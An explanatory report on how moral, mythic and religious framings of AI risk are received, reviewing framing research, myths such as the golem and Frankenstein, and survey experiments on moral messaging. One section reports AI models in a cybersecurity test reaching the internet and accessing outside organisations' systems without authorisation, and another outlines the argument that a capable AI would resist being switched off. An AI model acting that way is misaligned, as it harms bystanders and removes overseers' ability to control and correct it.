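# How moral and religious framings of AI risk are received by the public and by experts

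## What is a moral or religious framing, and how can its effect be measured?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm, whether through everyday uses such as surveillance and automated hiring or through events as large as human extinction. An engineer may warn about a security flaw, a campaigner about an injustice and a preacher about idolatry. Researchers in communication, psychology and the study of religion examine whether these differences in language make people worry more, support stricter rules or become less willing to compromise. Few have run experiments on religious language about AI risk, so much of the evidence comes from narrower uses of AI, other technologies or issues such as climate change, and it may not fully apply to AI risk.

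### Frames and messengers

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some considerations over others. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgment and propose a remedy. His example was American news about foreign civil wars during the cold war. Reporters treated the wars as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for "atheistic aggression" and recommended support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and its omissions can matter as much as its contents.

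Wording alone can greatly change what people choose. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of respondents chose the certain option. When the researchers described that same option as 400 deaths, 22% chose it.

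Scholars call this an equivalency frame because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. The encyclopedia entry *Framing Theory* contrasts it with emphasis frames, which raise different considerations that may all be relevant. Warnings about AI are nearly always emphasis frames. A warning about unfair treatment and a warning about repair costs give listeners different reasons, so a listener who changes her mind has not necessarily been tricked by the wording.

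A moral frame uses an argument about right and wrong, such as the claim that a technology harms people, treats them unfairly or takes away their liberty. A nonmoral frame uses practical considerations such as cost, feasibility or efficiency. A religious frame draws on God, scripture, doctrine or sacred duty. Most religious frames are also moral, but many moral frames are secular.

Moral and religious framings are defined by the content of a message, regardless of who delivers it. A programmer who quotes Isaiah is using a religious framing, while a pope discussing network security may not be. If listeners respond differently to identical words depending on who speaks them, that is a messenger effect. A researcher who compares a bishop's sermon with an engineer's memo cannot tell whether a difference in response comes from the words or from the bishop's office. To separate the two, she has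 to attribute the same text to both speakers, which measures the messenger effect, and attribute both texts to the same speaker, which measures the framing effect.

### Moral foundations theory

Many framing researchers classify moral arguments using moral foundations theory, which traces human morality to a few intuitions that evolved and that culture then modifies. *Willingness to use moral reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) lists the standard five as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to put most weight on the individualizing foundations, while conservatives tend to weight all five more evenly. Moral reframing builds on that difference by arguing for a position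 from values the audience already holds.

Critics dispute the list, the measurements and the underlying idea. According to Behavioral Scientist's *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, the theory's own proponents accept that the original list was "arbitrary" and came from a review of five books and articles. Psychologists measure the foundations with a questionnaire. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) cites a consistency score of .24 for the loyalty questions in the original version, where .70 is a usual minimum. A revised version splits fairness into equality, which is grouped with care, and proportionality (reward according to merit), which is grouped with the binding foundations. Early samples were also narrow. In one key study from 2011, 80% of respondents were from the United States and 87% were White, according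 to *Testing Measurement Invariance of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire Across 27 Countries* (Iurino and Saucier, 2018). *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) analysed the revised questionnaire among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and found support for the separate foundations, but only weak support for dividing them into two groups.

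The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues reject the idea that morality rests on separate foundations. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argued that moral judgment follows a single pattern, in which an agent harms a vulnerable victim. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, found the same concern with harm across cultures. Liberals and conservatives would then differ mainly about who can be hurt. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in twelve studies in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. People's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable explained the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than the foundations did. One of the four clusters of possible victims was "the Divine". If this account is right, a believer who hears that AI offends God may see God as a victim,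 rather than respond from a separate intuition about purity. Researchers can still use the names of the foundations to label what a message contains without settling how the mind makes moral judgments.

### One event in five versions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the AI company's Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online. Anthropic later explained that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

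Without any framing, the fact is that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, left its test environment and entered outside systems. The wordings in the table are illustrations written for this report, not quotations.

| Framing | Wording | Whom or what the reader blames | What the reader wants done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical (nonmoral) | An AI agent left its test environment and entered outside systems because a network setting gave it a route to the internet. Test machines need stricter isolation and a check of every connection before each run. | A faulty configuration | Better engineering |
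| Economic (nonmoral) | An AI agent left its test environment and entered outside systems. Somebody has to pay for the investigation and the repairs. Compulsory insurance would cost less than one clean-up after another. | Rules that leave the bill with the wrong party | Insurance and liability law |
| Harm and fairness (moral) | An AI agent left its test environment and entered the systems of people who had never agreed to the test. A company put them in danger to improve its own product. That is wrong, and it owes them redress. | The developer | Compensation, and limits on tests that endanger bystanders |
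| Hubris (moral) | People built a machine they did not understand, put it in a box and trusted the box. Then the agent left its test environment and entered outside systems. Some powers are too great for human beings, and we should stop reaching for them. | Human pride | Restraint, perhaps giving the technology up |
| Religious | The prophets condemned those who bow down to the work of their own hands. An AI agent has left its test environment and entered outside systems, and still we look to such machines to save us. We shall answer to God for what we make. | Idolatry and neglect of a duty to God | Repentance, and AI only in the service of God and neighbour |

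A reader who accepts the technical version could be satisfied within a week, once engineers have closed the gap in isolation. That fix would not satisfy a reader who accepts the hubris version, because she objects to people holding such power at all. Her view is close to the religious one but doesn't require belief in God, since secular people can also feel an aversion to playing God, the sense that some interventions are wrong because they take powers that humans should not take.

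Anthropic faced a real choice of this kind. It first classed the incidents as infrastructure and operational errors, not as failures of alignment, the fit between a model's conduct and what its makers intend. The Decoder reported the company as saying that a prompt specifying which systems were off limits might have been enough to prevent them. By September, according to TechSpot, the company was describing both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned". The later account implies that the models need work, in addition to the network repairs and clearer instructions implied by the earlier one. The shift may be due to further investigation just as easily as to a change of emphasis.

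The five versions would make poor experimental materials because they differ in emotional force and in the remedy they propose, as well as in the kind of reason they give. A researcher who found that the hubris version alarmed people most could not tell which of these differences was responsible.

### How a survey experiment works

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) built their messages more carefully in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*. They tested arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, which are everyday uses of data and algorithms, not catastrophic AI risks. One of their three studies, on hiring algorithms, shows the method.

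1. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. Everyone read a neutral description of the algorithm and answered questions about it.
2. A week later the researchers assigned participants at random to one of three groups; 1,590 people completed this round.
3. The control group read the neutral description again. The other groups read that description plus some disadvantages and a factual example. In the moral message the disadvantages came with words such as "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". The nonmoral message dwelt on cost and inefficiency.
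4. Everyone reported their support for the technology again and answered further questions.
5. The researchers compared the groups' averages, allowing for each person's answers from the week before.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair because it spreads differences in age, faith, politics and liking for technology almost evenly across groups of about 500 people. If the gap between two groups' averages is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the text is the likely cause.

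The control message is just as necessary. If a study compares only a moral and a practical message, and readers of the moral one end up with stronger moral convictions, the moral message may have strengthened their convictions, or the practical message may have weakened those of its readers. Kodapanakkal and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment on political rhetoric for leaving that question open. Their own design has a small flaw, since both persuasive texts were longer than the control text. This affects the comparison between the moral and nonmoral messages less.

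### What can change in the reader

A message can change several things at once, and researchers can easily report one as if it stood for the others. Perceived risk is a belief about the world, while policy support is a view about what should happen. Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured perceived risk with statements such as "This technology would be risky for people". A person may think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose a new law because she distrusts the government that would enforce it.

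Moral conviction is the degree to which an attitude rests on beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. Two people may oppose a hiring algorithm equally strongly, one because it wastes money and the other because she thinks it is morally wrong. A cheaper algorithm might change the first person's mind.

Willingness to compromise is a separate outcome. Kodapanakkal and colleagues described two imaginary politicians who both shared the participant's position, one willing to bargain and one not, and asked how likely the participant was to support each. They also ran a game with real payoffs, in which participants learned that their partner held the opposite view and then chose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none. A deal went through only if both players picked the same policy. The researchers measured compromise as the share of the payoff that a participant's choice left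 to the partner.

That game is closer to behaviour than a rating is, but it is still some way from ordinary actions such as giving money, writing to a legislator or turning down a job. The gap matters because *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which pooled 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

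### How large is an effect?

Because surveys use different scales, researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary around their average. For example, if support for an AI law on a seven-point scale averages 4.0 in the control group and 4.3 among people who read a warning, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the warning supports the law more than about 58% of the control group does, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. At d = 0.8, that share is about 79%. By convention, 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

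In a later single-session study of hiring algorithms, Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that the moral message lowered support (d = −0.78), so the average person who read it was less favourable than about 78% of the control group.

Even a real effect can leave most people's views roughly unchanged. At d = 0.2, the bell curves of the two groups overlap by about 92%. The value of d also depends on how much people already disagreed. If specialists' answers vary half as much, the same shift of 0.3 points gives d = 0.4, so comparing a d from AI researchers with one from the general public is risky. Detecting small effects also requires large samples. Kodapanakkal and colleagues calculated that they needed 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.18. With 50 in each group, a simple comparison has that chance only if d is about 0.56 or more.

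### Correlations, focus groups and experiments

Suppose a poll finds that churchgoers worry more about AI than other people do. That is evidence of a correlation in that population, but age, education or politics might account for both the churchgoing and the worry. The poll also wouldn't show whether a sermon raises worry, since the churchgoers may have been worried before they heard one. The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Entman cites research on AIDS policy in which a majority backed patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

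A focus group, a small discussion led by a moderator, is good for learning which words and comparisons people use unprompted. If several members mention Frankenstein before the moderator does, the story comes readily to mind for them. Counting how many members hold a view is less useful because, as Entman notes, one participant can influence the rest.

Only an experiment supports the claim that a message caused a change, and only for one text and one sample, usually a few minutes after reading. Participants normally see a single message with no opposing one, whereas a person who hears elsewhere that AI is an idol will probably also hear that it cures diseases. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames.

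## Which moral, mythic and religious stories have been used to warn about AI?

Many warnings about AI borrow a story that listeners already know. Someone who calls a chatbot an idol, or a laboratory a Tower of Babel, does not need to explain what is wrong, who is to blame or what should be done, because listeners know this from the story. They may also apply parts of the story that do not fit AI.

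An outline of the technical argument helps show which parts of these stories are wrong. Developers train a system towards a goal they can measure, which is rarely quite what they want. If the system is weak, its mistakes are small and people correct them. A far more capable system could do enormous damage in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach its goal once off. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, a machine given the goal of making paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips, including people, without hating anyone. Separate arguments concern people who deliberately misuse AI, and companies or states that neglect safety because they are racing each other.

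| Story | What goes wrong | Who is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golem, sorcerer's apprentice | A servant follows a careless order to the letter, or nobody can stop it | The master | Better orders and a reliable way to stop |
| Frankenstein | A maker abandons his creature, which turns on him | The maker | Lasting care and responsibility |
| Prometheus, Babel | People reach for a power that belongs to the gods | Proud, ambitious humans | Restraint |
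| Pandora | Someone releases evils that nobody can put back | Whoever opens the box | Leave the box shut |
| Summoned demon | A sorcerer wrongly believes he can control what he calls up | The sorcerer and the demon | Do not call it up |
| Idol | People worship a thing they have made | The worshippers | Stop worshipping it |
| Antichrist | A deceiver gains power over the world with false promises | The deceiver and those he fools | Recognise and resist him |
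| Apocalypse | The present world ends in a final judgment | A sinful world | Repent and be ready |
| Oppenheimer | A scientist builds a terrible weapon and regrets it | The scientist and the state he serves | Refuse in time, or put the weapon under international control |

### Servants that obey

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of communication and control in machines and living things), used religious and mythic stories to warn about learning machines in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). His main example of such a machine was a program that played checkers. The golem of his title is the clay servant of Jewish legend. In the best-known version, retold in The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*, the sixteenth-century Rabbi Judah Löw of Prague brings the golem to life by putting a slip of paper with God's name in its mouth. He takes the slip out every Friday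 evening so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets. In the usual ending, the golem runs wild until the rabbi pulls out the slip.

The golem story is about a forgotten off switch, and Wiener mentions it only in passing. He draws his warning about obedience from other tales. In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the words that stop it and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish on a talisman for £200. Their son then dies in a factory accident, and his employer offers them £200. Such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and Wiener expected learning machines to follow instructions just as literally. He warned that a machine programmed by generals to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating their own side, unless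 they had included survival in the definition of victory.

Wiener's remedy was to keep a person in the loop. People usually get what they want by checking results as they go and adjusting, and the danger grows when nobody can inspect a machine's work until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. For machine translation, he proposed that an expert correct the output and so teach the machine. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against dangers engineers already understood, but of little value against an unrecognised one, such as a remote threat to the whole human race.

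This story is the closest to the technical argument, because the harm comes from the gap between what people ask for and what they want, without any ill will. It fits present-day AI less well in one respect, because a chatbot would understand that the parents want their son alive. Researchers now worry more that a system may understand what people want and still pursue something else, because its training rewarded something slightly different.

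Wiener also saw sorcery and simony (the sale of sacred powers) as the use of a great power for base ends, and he thought people who used automation only for personal profit, or to start a nuclear war, were committing the same sin. He criticized the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines because they never answer back and because he can blame them for decisions he doesn't want to take responsibility for. But Wiener did not want research to stop, and he was just as impatient with people who saw "only blasphemy" in machines that help us think. A Harvard Crimson review complained that he treated religion as secondary, which seems fair, since a reader could accept nearly all his warnings without believing in God.

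### Makers who go too far or walk away

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature on the night it wakes, and it turns to murder after people reject it. Victor's worst fault is neglect, though many people now use the name for any reckless invention. His story fits demands that companies monitor and repair their AI systems after release. It fits less well with the technical argument that a system could do harm because it was given the wrong goal, even if the company looked after it carefully, because the creature kills out of misery and revenge.

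Mary Shelley gave *Frankenstein* the subtitle *The Modern Prometheus*, after the Titan who stole fire for humanity and was chained to a rock by Zeus. In Genesis, the builders of Babel want a tower that reaches heaven, and God confuses their language so that they cannot finish it. These stories appeal to people who would object to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) even if it worked perfectly. Psychologists have measured this aversion to playing God as a trait. The technical argument, by contrast, would lose its force if researchers learned to give machines the right goals and could show that they had. Babel is also misleading because God stops the builders, whereas in the technical argument nobody can be counted on to step in.

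Another Greek story, Pandora's box, appears in the best-known technology warning of the turn of the century. Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He dated his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. AI appeared in the essay as intelligent robots. Joy wrote that "the new Pandora's boxes of genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics are almost open" (quoted by a critic in *Joy to the World*), and added that ideas, unlike uranium, do not need to be mined.

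Readers disagreed about what Bill Joy wanted. The critic in *Joy to the World* thought he was saying that technological research must stop. Dixon (2000), in *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems*, described a milder message, which called for broader public discussion and raised the possibility that scientists would voluntarily give up some lines of work. Joy's image of a box of evils makes the harsher reading easy, since the box is either open or shut. The image fits some AI models. Once a company has published a model's files, copies spread and nobody can recall them all. But a company can still withdraw or retrain a model that runs only on its own computers.

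J. Robert Oppenheimer's story is historical, but he gave it a religious tone. He directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and he later recalled a line from the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita: "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds." Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, used to paraphrase another of Oppenheimer's remarks when people asked him about dangerous research: when you see something "technically sweet," you go ahead and do it. In May 2023, when Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI, *The New York Times* reported that he no longer said this.

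The comparison with the atomic bomb fits scientists who know more than the public about what they are building, and governments that fear a rival will get there first. It fits the machine itself less well. The bomb did what its designers intended and was dangerous because of the people who might use it, whereas the technical argument about AI is that the machine may not do what its designers intended. Nuclear arms control is also an imperfect model for AI because, as Joy saw, inspectors can watch for uranium, but ideas are much harder to control.

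### The summoned demon

In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He reminded them of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and fails. The obvious lesson of those stories is never to summon it, but Musk proposed regulatory oversight at the event, and he went on to co-found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and found another, xAI, in 2023. This is hard to reconcile with a serious reading of the image, although someone who thinks others will develop AI anyway might want to take part in building it.

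The man with the pentagram illustrates overconfidence well. "Summoning" also describes modern AI better than "building" in one way, because developers train a system on data without writing its rules one by one, and they discover some of its abilities afterwards. But the demon is misleading, because it has wicked intentions before anyone calls it up, while an AI system gets its aims from training, which developers can change. Someone who pictures a demon may look for signs of hatred and feel reassured when a chatbot is polite, or may dismiss the whole warning because they don't believe machines can hate.

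Wiener told a similar tale from the *Thousand and One Nights*. A fisherman frees a jinni who has resolved to kill whoever lets him out of his jar. The fisherman flatters him into showing how he fitted inside, then shuts the lid. The fisherman survives because he is cleverer than the jinni, but a superintelligent machine would be cleverer than the people trying to contain it.

### Idols, the Antichrist and the end of the world

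The biblical prophets mocked idols because they could do nothing. Psalm 115 describes gods of silver and gold that have mouths but cannot speak. An idolatry warning therefore fits the risk that people trust AI too much, rely on it for comfort or let it make decisions they ought to make themselves. Wiener's criticism of "gadget worshipers" is a mostly secular version of this warning. The idolatry warning fits the extinction argument badly, because the mistake there is to underestimate the machine's power.

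Some recent warnings portray AI as both a powerless idol and a powerful monster. In 2026 Luiza Jarovsky, whose newsletter on AI governance has more than 95,000 subscribers, published a manifesto for "biological intelligence". This account of it relies on a critic, theposthumanist, whose *Gone Full Medieval with Better Tech* quotes the manifesto's attacks on the "idolatry of machines" and its demand that humans "tame the silicon beast", and describes the accompanying picture of Hercules killing the Hydra. The manifesto's readers could come away with quite different ideas of what to do, because the response to an idol is to stop believing in it, while the response to a beast is to use force. theposthumanist objects to both images because they rule out in advance that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and found Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 more measured but open to the same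 objection.

The Antichrist is the great deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit discussions of AI and religion and found people who cast AI in this role. The writer of one popular thread on a Christian forum feared that fusing human brains with AI could produce the Antichrist and bring about a cashless society like the one some readers find in the Book of Revelation.

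Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir, has used the story of the Antichrist against people who warn about AI. In four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued that a modern Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including catastrophe from AI, and offering a world government as protection. He drew on St Paul's warning about people who say "peace and safety". According to recordings that *The Washington Post* obtained, he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the earliest and most insistent in warning of extinction from AI, as the sort of people he meant.

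The Christian on Reddit uses the figure to argue for resisting AI, while Thiel uses the same figure to argue for resisting the people trying to restrain it. Thiel's version touches on a serious worry, that a body strong enough to halt AI everywhere could abuse its power, but it has no bearing on whether AI is safe.

The apocalypse is the story that people most often hear in warnings of extinction, even when the speaker is secular. The historian Thomas Moynihan distinguishes the two in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. In an apocalypse, the moral order finally triumphs as God judges the wicked and saves the faithful, whereas extinction leaves nobody to judge or save, and a universe without values. Believers can only prepare for the Last Judgment, but people who warn about extinction usually hope to prevent it. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It,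 Everyone Dies*, makes extinction conditional on someone building the technology, but a listener who hears only the second half may conclude that nothing can be done.

Moynihan accepts that older religious habits of thought can still distort how people describe AI risk, but he says the risk is real. Whether the warnings' resemblance to religion counts against them is a separate question.

### The same language in praise of AI

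Promoters of AI have used religious language at least as freely. Kurzweil, whose conversation alarmed Joy, forecasts a "Singularity", when AI surpasses human intelligence. Cheres and colleagues report that he has described the idea as a secular eschatology, a doctrine of the end times without God. They also report that in 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded Way of the Future, a short-lived church meant to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". On Reddit, they found users who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds, and others who called it a blessing to talk with an AI imitation of a dead relative. Much of this is half joking, as when one user said he was always polite to chatbots so that they would spare him when the revolution came.

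Religious hopes for a superhuman mind are older than computers. Moynihan cites the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that civilisation was growing a planetary brain and that its completion would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Some present-day accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, tell much the same story in terms of thermodynamics. Moynihan also finds religious hopes among safety advocates, some of whom expect a superintelligence with the right goals to answer every question and end every disagreement, rather like the thousand years of peace that some Christians await.

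This overlap is a problem for anyone who uses images of supernatural power as a warning. Someone who hears that AI will be like a god learns that it will be very powerful, and might fear it, worship it or invest in it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) suggests that "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Its example is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start the company. This is only Altman's recollection, but it is uncomfortable for Yudkowsky, who meant to warn people about AI.

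### How common are these stories?

A list of striking quotations can make religious warnings seem more common than they are. Anthis and colleagues sampled more broadly, collecting 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024. They analysed only the passages within two sentences of a term such as "chatbot" or "artificial intelligence". They also included 1,391,195 posts from verified Twitter accounts, with coverage ending in April 2023.

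Their software gave each word a position in a space with many dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. It then searched for a limited set of points, called discourse atoms, that it could combine to reconstruct the positions of all the words. The researchers named each atom based on the words nearest to it. For example, they gave the name "Existential Risk" to an atom from Twitter whose nearest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

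Anthis and colleagues list more than 60 frames, none of them religious. The nearest are "Existential Risk"; "Dystopia", whose closest words come from science fiction; and a frame about campaigns against AI that includes the word "doomsday". Films have their own frame, which includes "Terminator" and "RoboCop". The list is only a selection, and the method could easily miss a story that people tell in many different words. The texts also predate Thiel's lectures and the warnings of 2025 and 2026. Still, if talk of demons and idols had been common in AI news in the years they cover, the list would probably show some trace of it.

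The same researchers carried out 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The moral dangers the interviewees described were mostly racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies, and they often drew on history to explain them. A data scientist from India compared AI companies to the British traders who bought Indian cotton cheaply, processed it in Britain and sold it back, ruining the local textile industry. Another interviewee thought it foolish, given the history of slavery, to invent something more powerful than ourselves and then enslave it. God came up once, in a salesman's story about a bank whose engineers tried to build a "God bot" that could answer any question. When he typed that his laptop was broken, it told him to telephone the IT department.

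The public uses supernatural comparisons a little more readily, though seldom as warnings. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works, and sorted 11,790 answers into groups.

| Group | Examples | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculator, Swiss Army knife | 1,233 | 10% |
| Genie | Genie, wizard, fortune teller | 498 | 4% |
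| God | All-knowing deity | 141 | 1% |
| Folklore | Fairy godmother, Icarus, angel, devil | 78 | 1% |
| Thief | Stealer of other people's work | 57 | 0.5% |

The genie, god and folklore groups together make up about 6% of the answers, and most of those are friendly. People who compared AI to a genie tended to focus on its seemingly magical abilities, and the metaphors in every group except "thief" had warm associations on average. "God" became more common over the period. People who chose it trusted AI more than others did, after Cheng and colleagues controlled for age, sex, race and how much they used AI, though this is only a correlation. People were asked how AI works, and a question about its dangers might well have drawn more comparisons to devils.

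Cheres and colleagues found their 2,051 Reddit texts by searching for phrases such as "AI god" and "worship AI", so religious language was bound to be common in them. A language model then reduced the texts to 7,857 short statements and helped to group them by theme. The results give a good idea of the range of things people say, but not of how many people say them.

Counting religious language is difficult even with an unbiased sample. *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a rule-based method with language models on texts about climate change from religious and secular organisations. The results left open whether vocabulary alone is enough to identify religious language, and some of the models' replies said that more context was needed. Texts about AI would add another difficulty, because some software shares names with the stories in this section. A search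 for those stories would also find Prometheus, a program for monitoring servers, and Babel, a tool for translating JavaScript.

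## Do moral arguments turn people against a technology, and what else do they change?

Few researchers have tested how audiences respond to religious imagery about AI, such as demons, idols or golems. Psychologists have more often tested moral arguments, such as the claim that a technology harms people or treats them unfairly. Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested moral arguments about crime surveillance and hiring algorithms, and looked for side effects as well as persuasion. A campaigner who wins people over with a moral argument may also make them less willing to compromise, which matters if a law needs votes from people who disagree.

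### Moral and practical arguments persuade about equally

In the surveillance experiment, 2,151 people gave their views on a crime-surveillance technology and, a week later, read one of four texts. One moral message used words such as "harm", "misuse" and "damage". The other appealed to liberty and called the technology intrusive. The nonmoral message said it was costly and unfeasible, and the control text only described the technology.

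The two-session hiring experiment, with 1,590 people, followed the same plan but had only one moral message, which was about harm and fairness. The one-session hiring experiment reused those texts with 1,015 new people. The table shows each message's effect relative to the control text, as Cohen's d.

| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
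| Surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| Surveillance | Nonmoral | −0.43 | −0.10 (marginal) |
| Hiring, two sessions | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| Hiring, two sessions | Nonmoral | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring, one session | Moral (harm and fairness) | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| Hiring, one session | Nonmoral | −0.67 | −0.20 |

The argument about cost turned people against the technology about as much as the moral arguments did. In the surveillance experiment, the three persuasive messages had nearly the same effect, and the average reader of any of them was less favourable than about two-thirds of the control group. The effects were larger in the one-session experiment, perhaps because participants in the other two had stated an opinion a week earlier and some stuck to it.

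The researchers designed the surveillance experiment to test a form of moral reframing. They expected people who cared most about harm or liberty to respond more to the message that matched their concern, but found no sign of this, so they treat the experiment's other results as exploratory. They registered their predictions for the hiring experiments in advance, and the same pattern appeared in both.

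### Moral conviction rises or falls with the kind of argument

As a side effect, every moral message raised moral conviction (last column of the table). The nonmoral messages lowered it, although the drop in the surveillance experiment could plausibly be due to chance (p = .08).

In the one-session experiment, the average reader of the moral message had a stronger moral conviction about hiring algorithms than roughly 71% of the control group, while the average reader of the nonmoral message had a weaker conviction than roughly 58% of the control group. Both messages turned readers against the algorithm by similar amounts, so the difference can't be due to one message being more persuasive than the other.

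The nonmoral message made people's position less of a moral matter to them, but it also made them more certain of that position (d = 0.20) and more extreme (d = 0.44). The moral message strengthened every aspect of the attitude that the researchers measured, including how important and how central it was to the person. People began with fairly moral attitudes to these technologies, averaging between 4.65 and 5 on a seven-point scale, so their attitudes had room to become more or less moral.

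### People become somewhat less willing to compromise

Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured compromise only in the one-session hiring experiment. Besides the questions about two political candidates and the paid negotiation game, they asked participants how willing they were to work with each of two managers. Both managers shared the participant's position on the algorithm, but only one was open to concessions.

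The table gives the comparisons they reported, again as Cohen's d. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and a dash marks a comparison they did not report.

| Measure | Moral compared with control | Moral compared with nonmoral | Nonmoral compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for uncompromising candidate | +0.22* | +0.16* | – |
| Support for compromising candidate | – | −0.11 | −0.07 |
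| Willingness to work with uncompromising manager | +0.15* | +0.14 | – |
| Willingness to work with compromising manager | – | −0.25* | +0.04 |
| Share of payoff left to partner in the game | −0.16* | – | −0.06 |

All seven comparisons involving the moral message point towards less compromise, and five are significant. But three of those five, including the game result, only just passed the usual threshold of p < .05, and all seven come from the same people, so they aren't independent. The evidence that moral messages reduce compromise is weaker than the evidence that they raise moral conviction.

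The effects are also small. If the shares in the game had a standard deviation of 0.25, a d of −0.16 would mean that readers of the moral message left their partners, on average, 4 percentage points less of the payoff. The policies were 20 points apart, so most people who read the message would have made the same choice without it.

The researchers had also predicted that practical arguments would make people more willing to compromise, but this did not happen on any of the three measures where they compared the nonmoral message with the control text. An argument about cost may avoid the hardening that comes with a moral argument, but on this evidence it doesn't make people more willing to compromise.

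Moral conviction may not be what made people less flexible. The moral message also made the issue more important to them, and people may bargain less over things that matter to them, moral or not. More extreme views alone are a poor explanation, since the nonmoral message also made people more extreme without significantly changing how they played the game.

Whether any of this is a drawback depends on the campaigner's goal. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point out that people with strong moral convictions take more part in politics, which is useful to a movement that needs volunteers. A campaigner seeking a complete ban on a technology may welcome supporters who refuse to compromise, but a legislator trying to win a majority for an imperfect bill would have more reason to worry about them.

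### Anger, disgust and thoughts of cost

In both hiring experiments, the moral message made people angrier about the algorithm than the control text did (d = 0.32 and 0.37) and more disgusted by it (d = 0.23 and 0.42). The nonmoral message had neither effect. People who felt more disgust also had stronger moral convictions in both experiments, but people who felt more anger had stronger convictions only in the two-session experiment. In the one-session experiment, the nonmoral message made people think more about financial cost (d = 0.55), and people who thought more about cost tended to have weaker moral convictions.

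This suggests that disgust and perhaps anger turn an opinion into a moral conviction, and that thinking about money has the opposite effect. The evidence is tentative because the researchers measured emotions and convictions in the same sitting and did not manipulate either separately. People may equally have decided that the algorithm was wrong and then felt disgusted by it. Fear was not associated with moral conviction, and both kinds of message made the technology seem riskier, so neither fear nor perceived risk explains why the two messages moved conviction in opposite directions.

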